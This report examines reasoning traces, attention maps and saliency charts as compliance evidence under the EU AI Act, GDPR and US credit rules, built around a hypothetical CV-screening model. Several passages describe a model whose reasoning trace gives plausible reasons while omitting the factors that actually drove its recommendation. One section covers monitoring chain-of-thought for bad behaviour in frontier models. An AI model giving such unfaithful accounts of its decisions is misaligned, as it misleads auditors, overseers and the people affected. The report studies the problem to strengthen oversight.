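# Reasoning traces, attention maps and saliency maps as compliance evidence for AI auditors

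## What reasoning traces, attention maps and saliency maps are, and who examines them

Reasoning traces, attention maps and saliency maps are records that people use to explain the output of an AI system. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. An attention map shows the weights that a model's attention layers use to combine information from different parts of the input. A saliency map scores each pixel, word or other input feature by its estimated influence on the output. Saliency maps are part of a wider family of methods called feature attribution, whose results are often bar charts.

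Attention is a working part of the model, and the researchers who introduced saliency maps used them to locate objects in photographs. Neither these maps nor reasoning traces began as evidence for regulators. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay on AI assurance, attributes their arrival in compliance files to legal pressure. Laws such as the EU AI Act require transparency, so companies generate explanations and include attribution charts and attention pictures in their technical documentation.

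Suppose a provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market, sells employers a language model that reads a CV, writes out some reasoning and then recommends inviting or rejecting the candidate. The provider claims that a candidate's sex does not affect the result, and submits three exhibits to an auditor, who has to decide what they prove. The first is an attention map of one CV, dark over the job titles and pale over the candidate's first name. The second is a feature attribution chart that ranks parts of the CV by influence, with the first name near the bottom. The third is a folder of 500 reasoning traces, none of which mentions sex.

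### How each exhibit comes about

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer derives three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can draw on, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer's output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

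$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose the scaled scores for "engineer", "Maria" and "hockey" are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an attention map shades each word according to its weight. The map shows these weights, which are the softmax term of the formula, but not *V*, the vectors they multiply. A small weight on a vector of large numbers can change the result more than a large weight on a vector close to zero.

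A model also produces more than one set of weights, because each attention layer runs several attention operations, known as heads, side by side. Vaswani and colleagues' model had eight heads per layer and six layers in the half that reads the input, so reading one sentence produced 48 tables of weights. Current models have many more. Anyone who draws a single map has to pick one table or average several.

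Saliency maps come from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a network gives to a class of object. In a linear model this is easy. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it by a linear function in the immediate neighbourhood of one image *I*<sub>0</sub>, using the derivative of the class score *S<sub>c</sub>* at that point as the weights:

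$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel gets a high value if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, so the map shows the strength of each pixel's influence but not its direction. On such a map of a CV, a first name that counted against the candidate would look the same as one that counted in the candidate's favour.

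Charts for text and tables more often come from LIME or SHAP, which *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, places among the most widely used techniques. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The bars on a LIME chart are the linear model's weights. SHAP scores a feature by how much the output differs with and without it, averaged over combinations of the other features. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* points out that a LIME chart describes the linear model and doesn't show how far the linear model departs from the real one.

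A reasoning trace, unlike an attention map or a saliency map, is ordinary model output. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The model generates the reasoning before the answer, so the trace is part of the input to the answer. It can therefore influence the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which someone computes or writes after the decision.

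The trace may still be incomplete. When the model generates the word "reject", its attention layers draw on the CV as well as the trace, so information can pass from the CV to the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that any account a model gives of its own output calls for caution, because the same process generates both the account and the prediction, without access to information about how the prediction came about. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, note that the model picks each next word at random from the most likely candidates. The same CV can therefore yield a different trace on a second run, and perhaps a different recommendation.

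### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces human readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Suppose the CV model rejects a candidate because the dates on the CV are in American format, a habit it learned in training. A trace that gives limited management experience as the reason is plausible but unfaithful. An attribution chart with all its weight on the slashes in the dates is faithful but implausible, because most recruiters would think it was a software fault.

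Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning are dangerous in legal settings. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They also argue that people can't check whether an explanation is faithful by judging whether it is sensible, because that measures only plausibility, and anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. An auditor who reads all 500 traces and finds them sensible has therefore shown that they are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

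An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and do better work, even though the highlights didn't show how it reached its output.

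Researchers agree more on what faithfulness means than on how to establish it. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for reasoning traces. The model's internal activations must encode the content of a reasoning step, and that encoding must causally contribute to the output.

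Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or a given range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This suits an auditor better than a yes-or-no test. The CV provider needs an explanation that is accurate about the influence of an applicant's sex, but can tolerate some error about the value of a typing certificate.

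### What auditors ask of any evidence

Financial auditors have long had rules for judging the value of evidence. These rules are meant for company accounts, so applying them to an AI system is an analogy, but most of it holds. In the United States, the rules are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The latest amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

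The international counterpart is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revision that would strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. Comments are open until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027, so the existing ISA 500 remains in force. The American and international rules agree on the basic test. The UK text of ISA 500, from the FRC, the British audit regulator, defines the quality of evidence as its relevance and reliability, as AS 1105 does, and auditors must then ask whether they have enough evidence.

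Relevance is the relationship between the evidence and the claim. Under AS 1105, it depends partly on whether a procedure tests the claim directly. The claim here concerns the effect of sex on the recommendation, but the provider's attention map shows how heavily certain layers weighted certain words, so it does not test the claim directly. Even if pale shading on a first name meant that the name had no influence, other details in a CV can reveal a candidate's sex, such as a women's college or a period of maternity leave. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) applies the same test to data from inside a model: access alone does not make the data usable evidence, and a reviewer must be able to check that they belong to the case at hand.

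The PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from an independent source than from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly than through someone else, and when it is an original document than a converted copy. The CV provider produced and chose all three exhibits itself, and turned two of them into pictures. Under AS 1105, an auditor who uses such information should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it.

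The folder of 500 traces looks strongest on sufficiency, which measures the quantity of evidence, but under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. If the model's traces omit sex even when it changed the decision, collecting 5,000 of them will not fix the omission. How the provider chose the 500 traces also matters, because the PCAOB does not let auditors project results from hand-picked items to a whole population.

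Auditors may question a company's staff, but their answers alone are never enough to show that a control works. This rule is also worth applying to a model's account of its own decision, because reading that account is more like interviewing an employee than inspecting a record.

### Three claims an exhibit may support

To judge whether an exhibit is relevant, an auditor needs to know exactly what the provider claims. The provider may offer it to support a claim about one decision ("the model rejected this candidate for lack of a driving licence"), about the system's general behaviour ("sex does not affect the result"), or about a process ("a recruiter reviewed every rejection before it went out").

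According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), readers in compliance work want either the true reason for a decision or a general understanding of what the system will do. Technical writers call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate local explanations with individual customers, and global ones with developers, validators and regulators. Damen and colleagues read the EU AI Act as requiring both, because a person who wants to complain needs an explanation of their own case.

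The CV provider's claim is general, so explanations of individual decisions cannot prove it, however many there are. A single pair of CVs that differ only in the candidate's sex and reliably receive different recommendations would refute it. The attention map covers one decision and the traces cover 500. The attribution chart might cover one candidate or thousands, because LIME explains single outputs while SHAP can explain one output or many. The auditor therefore has to ask which method the provider used and on what data.

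Claims about process need a different kind of evidence. AS 1105 separates tests of controls, such as inspecting records for signs of authorisation, from substantive procedures, which look for errors in the figures. To show that a recruiter reviewed each rejection, the provider would need an event log, which software creates automatically to record inputs, outputs and actions. A reasoning trace is irrelevant to that claim. Even a perfect log would not help with the claim about sex, because a recruiter can open and approve a biased recommendation every time. Li and colleagues want anyone who bases a claim on a reasoning trace to state which property the claim is about, which steps of the argument they have tested and which they have assumed.

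### Who reads the evidence

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against set standards or rules. Several groups conduct such evaluations or rule on their results, and they do not all need the same claim proved.

| Reader | What the reader decides | Claim that usually matters most |
|---|---|---|
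| Internal auditor | Whether the company's own controls and explanations are good enough | Process, then general behaviour |
| Notified body (an independent organisation that an EU state designates to assess certain products before sale) | Whether the product meets the legal requirements | General behaviour and process |
| Market surveillance authority (a national body that polices products already on the market) | Whether a system breaks the rules and what must change | General behaviour, or one decision after a complaint |
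| Bank supervisor | Whether a bank understands and controls the models it relies on | General behaviour and process |
| Court | Whether someone broke the law in the dispute before it | Often one decision |
| Outside evaluator of a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable general models) | Whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, and whether safeguards would catch them | General behaviour |

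Internal auditors usually see these traces and maps first. Damen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act does not require internal auditors to be involved, but consider their involvement valuable. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Notified bodies are independent, but they examine only certain categories of system. A market surveillance authority may take up a case after a complaint, which anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can make.

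Bank supervisors have thought about explanations for longer than most. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn them that an explanation may seem plausible even when it misrepresents the model's decision. They expect supervisors who ask whether a model is explainable to conclude, in many cases, "yes, to a certain extent". The newest American guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced guidance from 2011 but gives supervisors little help with a system like the CV model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reported that the new guidance does not cover generative AI.

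An evaluator of a frontier laboratory may want to know whether a person or an automated monitor reading the reasoning traces would notice a particular kind of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues call this monitorability, and count a behaviour as monitorable if the monitor detects it more accurately than a baseline on cases held back for the test. The result depends on the monitor as well as the trace, so it may not hold for a different monitor.

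## What the EU AI Act asks a provider to prove

Much like older EU laws on toys and lifts, the EU AI Act requires a provider to demonstrate that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on sale. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the CV-screening model is a high-risk system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that some other software for employers is not high-risk.

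The Act's wording does not support the assumptions, common among companies, that it requires such systems to be explainable and that a heatmap or an attribution chart can prove that they are. The requirements name no explanation method, and they refer to explaining an output in only one clause, which begins "where applicable". They are much more specific about test results, including results on discrimination.

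### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the CV model, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by separate EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

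Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Their draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the starting date to depend on whether standards were available, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standard is ready. An auditor should check the Official Journal for a listed standard at the time of the audit. Without one, there is no official benchmark for adequate transparency, so the provider has to describe and defend its own solution.

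A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the starting date can go on selling the same type and model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. An auditor should therefore ask the CV provider when it made its first sale and what it has changed since. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change. A useful guide is the Act's definition of a "substantial modification", reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which includes unplanned changes that affect whether the system meets the requirements.

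Nobody can enforce the Act's high-risk requirements against the CV provider until December 2027. An audit before then is either preparation or a customer's condition. Other laws already prohibit sex discrimination in recruitment.

### Technical documentation

An assessor starts with the technical documentation. Under Article 11, in the European Commission's amended text, the provider must write it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must also demonstrate compliance, so a description of the system alone is not enough.

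Annex IV sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Much of this is a description of the system, including its version, hardware, design choices and the origin of its training data. The testing requirements matter most for the CV provider's claim. The provider must describe its test procedures and test data, and state how it measured accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". It must also include its test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other parts of the annex require the provider to state the degree of accuracy for specific groups of people and the foreseeable risks of discrimination, and to explain why the chosen metrics suit the system.

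None of the CV provider's three exhibits is a test report. The attention map has no metric or pass mark. The 500 traces could be used in a test, but the provider has not measured anything with them. The attribution chart comes closest because it covers thousands of candidates, which makes it at least a measurement.

The provider might instead try to file the chart under Annex IV's requirement to describe "the relevance of the different parameters". An engineer would take a language model's parameters to be its internal weights, but a lawyer might read the word as the factors the system takes into account. On the lawyer's reading, the chart belongs in the file as part of the description of the design. It still would not settle whether the system discriminates, because a low bar for the first name does not show how much other signs of gender, such as a women's college or maternity leave, affected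 the result.

The signature gives the assessor a named person to question. The documentation must also identify the version, so the date helps the assessor check that the provider tested the version now on sale, whereas an undated picture of one CV could come from any version.

Smaller companies can give the same information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are companies too big to count as small or medium-sized, but with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. The Act still requires companies that use the simplified form to demonstrate compliance, but using it is not a sign of evasion.

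### Logs

Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale, and check how it operates when a deployer uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months.

Article 12 does not mention explanations, and it lists in detail what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to log. The provider of a CV-screening tool could reasonably record the model version, the CV, the recommendation, the time and the recruiter's final decision.

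The log could also include each reasoning trace. It would then show that the model generated that text on that date, but not that the text was true. This would be useful if someone later doubted where a trace came from. The attention map and the attribution chart are relevant to Article 12 only if the system produces them automatically for every candidate.

### Transparency to the employer

Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". In the CV case, the deployer is the employer. The article does not specify the type or degree of transparency, but both must be appropriate and allow the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations. The belief that the Act requires explainable models comes mainly from this article.

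An employer has to interpret the output, which is a narrower task than understanding how the model works. Suppose the CV model gives a candidate 62 out of 100. To interpret that score, a recruiter needs to know what the scale measures, how often candidates with 62 turn out to be suitable, and which jobs or groups the score is less accurate for. Good instructions could supply all this without explaining how the model works internally.

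There is a reasonable case that the Act requires providers to explain a system's output. A recruiter who sees only the word "reject" can hardly interpret it, and the Act's introductory recitals, which are not binding, mention explainability when they describe transparency. Damen and colleagues go further and find a need for both local and global explanations in the Act. Even on this reading, the provider could choose how to explain the output, for example with a simple scoring rule, a list of unmet job requirements or a well-tested attribution method. It would still have to show that the explanation helped the employer.

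Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output". The provider must therefore describe an explanation feature if the system has one, but the clause does not clearly require the provider to build one. The instructions must also include, again only "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output.

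Engineering guides tend to omit this distinction. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* tells developers that explainability techniques "directly provide information relevant to explain the system's output". This is sensible advice on what to build, but as a reading of the law it assumes that whatever the technique produces does explain the output, which an auditor has to test.

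Offering an explanation also creates a risk for the provider, because Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If the CV provider's instructions tell recruiters that the reasoning trace gives the reasons for a rejection, the provider needs evidence that the traces are faithful as well as plausible. It could instead leave out the traces, or write that the model produces the trace before its recommendation and that the trace may omit factors that influenced the result. This weaker claim would be easier to support, but it might make the product harder to sell.

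The instructions must also state the accuracy level against which the provider has tested the system, any known circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights, and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. For a product that screens job applicants, separate figures for women and men seem clearly appropriate, and an employer can learn more about sex discrimination from them than from any of the three exhibits.

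### Human oversight and accuracy

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the CV case, recruiters must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it goes wrong, and disregard or reverse a recommendation. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". An attention map or attribution chart could be one of these tools, but the words "for example" and "available" make it hard to argue that the article requires one.

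A reasoning trace may be more useful here than anywhere else in the Act. If a trace lists the lack of a driving licence as a reason to reject a candidate, but the licence is on page two of the CV, the recruiter can see the mistake and overrule the model. This works even if the trace is unfaithful, as long as it contains a claim the recruiter can check.

Reasoning traces can also do harm. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and a fluent paragraph of reasons may make a recruiter more willing to accept a bad recommendation. The traces alone don't show whether they help more than they harm. To test this, the provider could give recruiters a set of CVs with known errors in the recommendations, show the traces to only half of the recruiters, and count how many errors each group catches. The results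 would belong in the assessment that Annex IV requires of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and doesn't mention explanations. The provider has to show that the system reaches an appropriate level of each and performs consistently throughout its life. Because a language model can give different answers to the same CV, one check is to run each CV several times and count how often the recommendation changes. The attention map and the attribution chart can't show how often that happens. The traces could help only if the folder contained repeated runs of the same CVs with their recommendations.

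### The explanation owed to a candidate

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer has used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, does not already provide it.

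The employer, not the provider, owes this explanation. It must be "clear and meaningful" and cover both the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". A rejected candidate might learn that the model ranked all 300 applicants, that a recruiter read only the top 40 CVs, and that the missing driving licence was decisive. The first two facts come from the employer's procedure and logs.

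The third fact may have to come from the model, so the employer depends on the provider for it. If no recruiter ever read the candidate's CV, the employer has no reasons of its own to give and might copy the reasoning trace into its reply. If the trace is false, the candidate gets a false explanation. Even an accurate attention map would hardly be clear or meaningful to a job applicant. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants Article 86 explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively. For that purpose, a wrong reason may be worse than none, because the candidate will spend time disputing something that did not affect the result.

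The starting date of this right is less clear than that of the provider's duties. Before the amendment, it was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the right already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An employer could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so no candidate can use the right before then.

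### Who checks the evidence

The provider of the CV model decides whether all this amounts to compliance, and no outsider has to see the technical documentation before the product goes on sale. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently involve a notified body. The rest follow Annex VI, under which the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation.

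The first official to read it may therefore be from a market surveillance authority. These authorities have had powers under the Act since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The high-risk duties they will enforce begin later. Annex VII sets out what a notified body may demand, and Article 74 does the same for a market surveillance authority.

| What the assessor wants | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
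|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Examines all of it | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access, where relevant and necessary | Full access, where relevant and necessary |
| More tests | May require the provider to run them, and runs its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory | May test the system under its general powers over products |
| The model or its code | The trained model and its parameters, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have failed | The source code, on a reasoned request, if it is necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient |

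The order of these powers affects which exhibits an assessor can verify. An attention map is the least direct evidence for a claim about discrimination and the hardest to check, because recomputing it requires the model's internal weights, which a notified body can access only as a last resort. Source code alone would not be enough, because the weights are separate from the code. LIME and some versions of SHAP require only the ability to run the model many times. The same is true of a paired test, in which the assessor submits the same CV twice with only the candidate's sex changed. A notified body that doubts a claim about discrimination can therefore order a direct test of it well before it is entitled to access the model's weights.

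The EU's general regulation on product checks also lets market surveillance authorities obtain samples under a cover identity and examine them, and the Act allows them to do this remotely. In principle, an authority could subscribe to the CV service as an ordinary customer, submit invented CVs and compare the results. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, may request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which should answer without undue delay.

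A private auditor hired by the provider has none of these powers. The auditor can see only what the contract allows, so the contract should include the right to run tests on the version that customers use. If the provider refuses, the auditor should record that in the finding, because the Act would let an authority ask for more.

### Fines for misleading evidence

Article 99, in the text published by activeMind.legal, penalises supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to a notified body or a national authority "in reply to a request". A provider that submits a poor explanation therefore does not automatically face a fine. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A CV provider with 200 employees and a turnover of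 €40 million would risk a fine of up to €400,000.

This rule covers only information supplied "in reply to a request", so it would not apply to a chart in a sales brochure or to traces that the provider gave a private auditor. It could apply if an authority asked how the provider had tested for sex discrimination, and the provider sent the 500 traces without mentioning that staff had removed those that referred to sex. The answer would be incomplete even if every trace were genuine. An authority that asked for test results and received only an attention map could make a similar complaint, particularly if the provider had withheld unfavourable results.

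Breaches of the provider's main obligations carry higher fines than supplying misleading information. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for most of them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Once the duties begin, a provider that had never tested for discrimination would risk these higher fines.

### If the model comes from another company

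The CV provider probably built its product on a general-purpose model from a large AI company rather than training its own language model. The makers of such models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. For example, they must tell companies that build on their models what the models' capabilities and limitations are. They do not have to prove that another company's CV-screening product treats women and men equally.

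The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, it may evaluate a general-purpose model, request information and corrective measures from the provider, and impose sanctions. Eduverse gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million. The Commission can seek access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It could also examine reasoning traces.

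Model makers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter, which concerns severe risks from the most advanced models, mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one example of an emerging safety measure. The chapter creates no general duty to hand over traces, and it gives the CV provider no right to obtain the model's original reasoning from its supplier.

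When the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, the AI Office, part of the Commission, generally supervises the product instead of a national authority. The law firm Cooley lists exceptions in areas such as policing and finance. According to Cuatrecasas, the Office's powers include requests for information, on-site inspections and fines. An auditor of the CV model should therefore find out early who made the underlying model, because this determines which authority may eventually read the file.

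### What the CV provider should submit

The provider wants to prove that sex does not affect the recommendation. Under the Act, that proof fits most naturally in the testing part of the technical documentation. A signed report there should state which version the provider tested, on which CVs, how it measured differences between women and men, and what it found. The attribution chart could accompany the report if the provider explained the method and the data. The attention map adds almost nothing. The traces belong with the material on human oversight, together with evidence of how recruiters use them.

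Privacy law is a weak reason for a provider not to collect data on sex for such a test, because EU data protection law does not count sex among the "special categories" of data that need extra protection. Health and ethnic origin are special categories, so testing for discrimination on those grounds needs more care. The new Article 4a allows providers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as access controls and deletion afterwards. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. A provider should therefore start with invented CVs, which it can produce in pairs and in any number.

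## What credit, data protection, banking, medical device and court rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires a provider's instructions to be correct, but it does not expressly require an explanation to give the real reasons for a decision. Two older bodies of law do require this. EU data protection law entitles people to know how an automated system actually used their data, and American credit law requires lenders who refuse a loan to name the factors they actually considered. Both require what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithful explanations, so a plausible explanation that misstates the reasons does not comply.

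Bank supervisors and courts tend to treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among several, and their rules are less explicit about whether it must be true.

### Data protection: the Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them from the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An employer that lets the CV model reject candidates by itself must therefore give them this information. If a recruiter genuinely makes each decision, the employer can argue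 that the right does not apply, and the candidate may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

The leading authority on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

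CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. It had already given her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company gave her no further information, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, considered that the company had done enough. CK then went to court herself.

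The Vienna court that heard the new case appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers.

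The court had good reason to want a check. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the phone company had acted on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. It looked as though Dun & Bradstreet had explained a different calculation from the one it used. An auditor can face the same problem when a feature attribution chart describes last year's version of a model, or when a reasoning trace comes from a second run on the same CV.

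#### What the company must explain

The Court of Justice held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the specific result. A general description of how such systems work would not be enough, nor would an accurate account of a different calculation. If the Vienna court found that the real assessment differed from the one CK was told about, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached the real result.

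The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a controller does not meet this requirement by providing only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the process. It reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to give their point of view on it and contest it. The controller still has this duty when its system is complicated.

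The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. In the CV case it might read, "If you had held a driving licence, the system would have recommended an interview." The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in CK's case.

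Counterfactual explanations suit auditors because anyone with access to the model can test them. If a candidate is told that a driving licence would have got her an interview, the auditor can add one to her CV, run it again several times and see whether the recommendation changes. But a counterfactual can be true and still leave out something important. Suppose that changing the candidate's first name from Maria to Mario would also have got her an interview. The explanation about the driving licence would still be correct, but she would not learn from it that the model had treated her differently because of her sex.

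The CV provider's exhibits would fail this standard for different reasons. The attention weights are part of the calculation, so the provider could say that the model "actually applied" them, but a rejected candidate could learn no more from an attention map than from a formula. The reasoning trace is easy to read, but the provider would have to prove that it shows what decided the case. An attribution chart made with LIME describes a simplified model, so the provider would have to show that this model matches the real one for CVs like the candidate's.

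#### Who can check it

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the company was telling the truth. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but an ordinary person who receives a false account of a scoring method usually cannot show that it is false.

Authorities and courts can get more information than the person seeking an explanation. The GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that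 the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason for a provider to give an authority only an attention map. The judgment does not help a private auditor in the same way, because the auditor still depends on the contract. But the auditor can usefully ask whether the provider has ever explained a decision to a candidate or an authority, and compare any such explanation with the exhibits.

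### Credit refusals under Regulation B

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Since 1976 it has required them to give reasons when they take "adverse action", for example by refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons, so they cannot merely tell an applicant that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

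*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary's example is "age of automobile".

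This strictness is meant to help applicants act on the real reason for a refusal. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because her file wrongly records an unpaid debt, but the notice gives "length of residence" as the reason. She may wait a year to reapply when she could have had the error corrected in a week.

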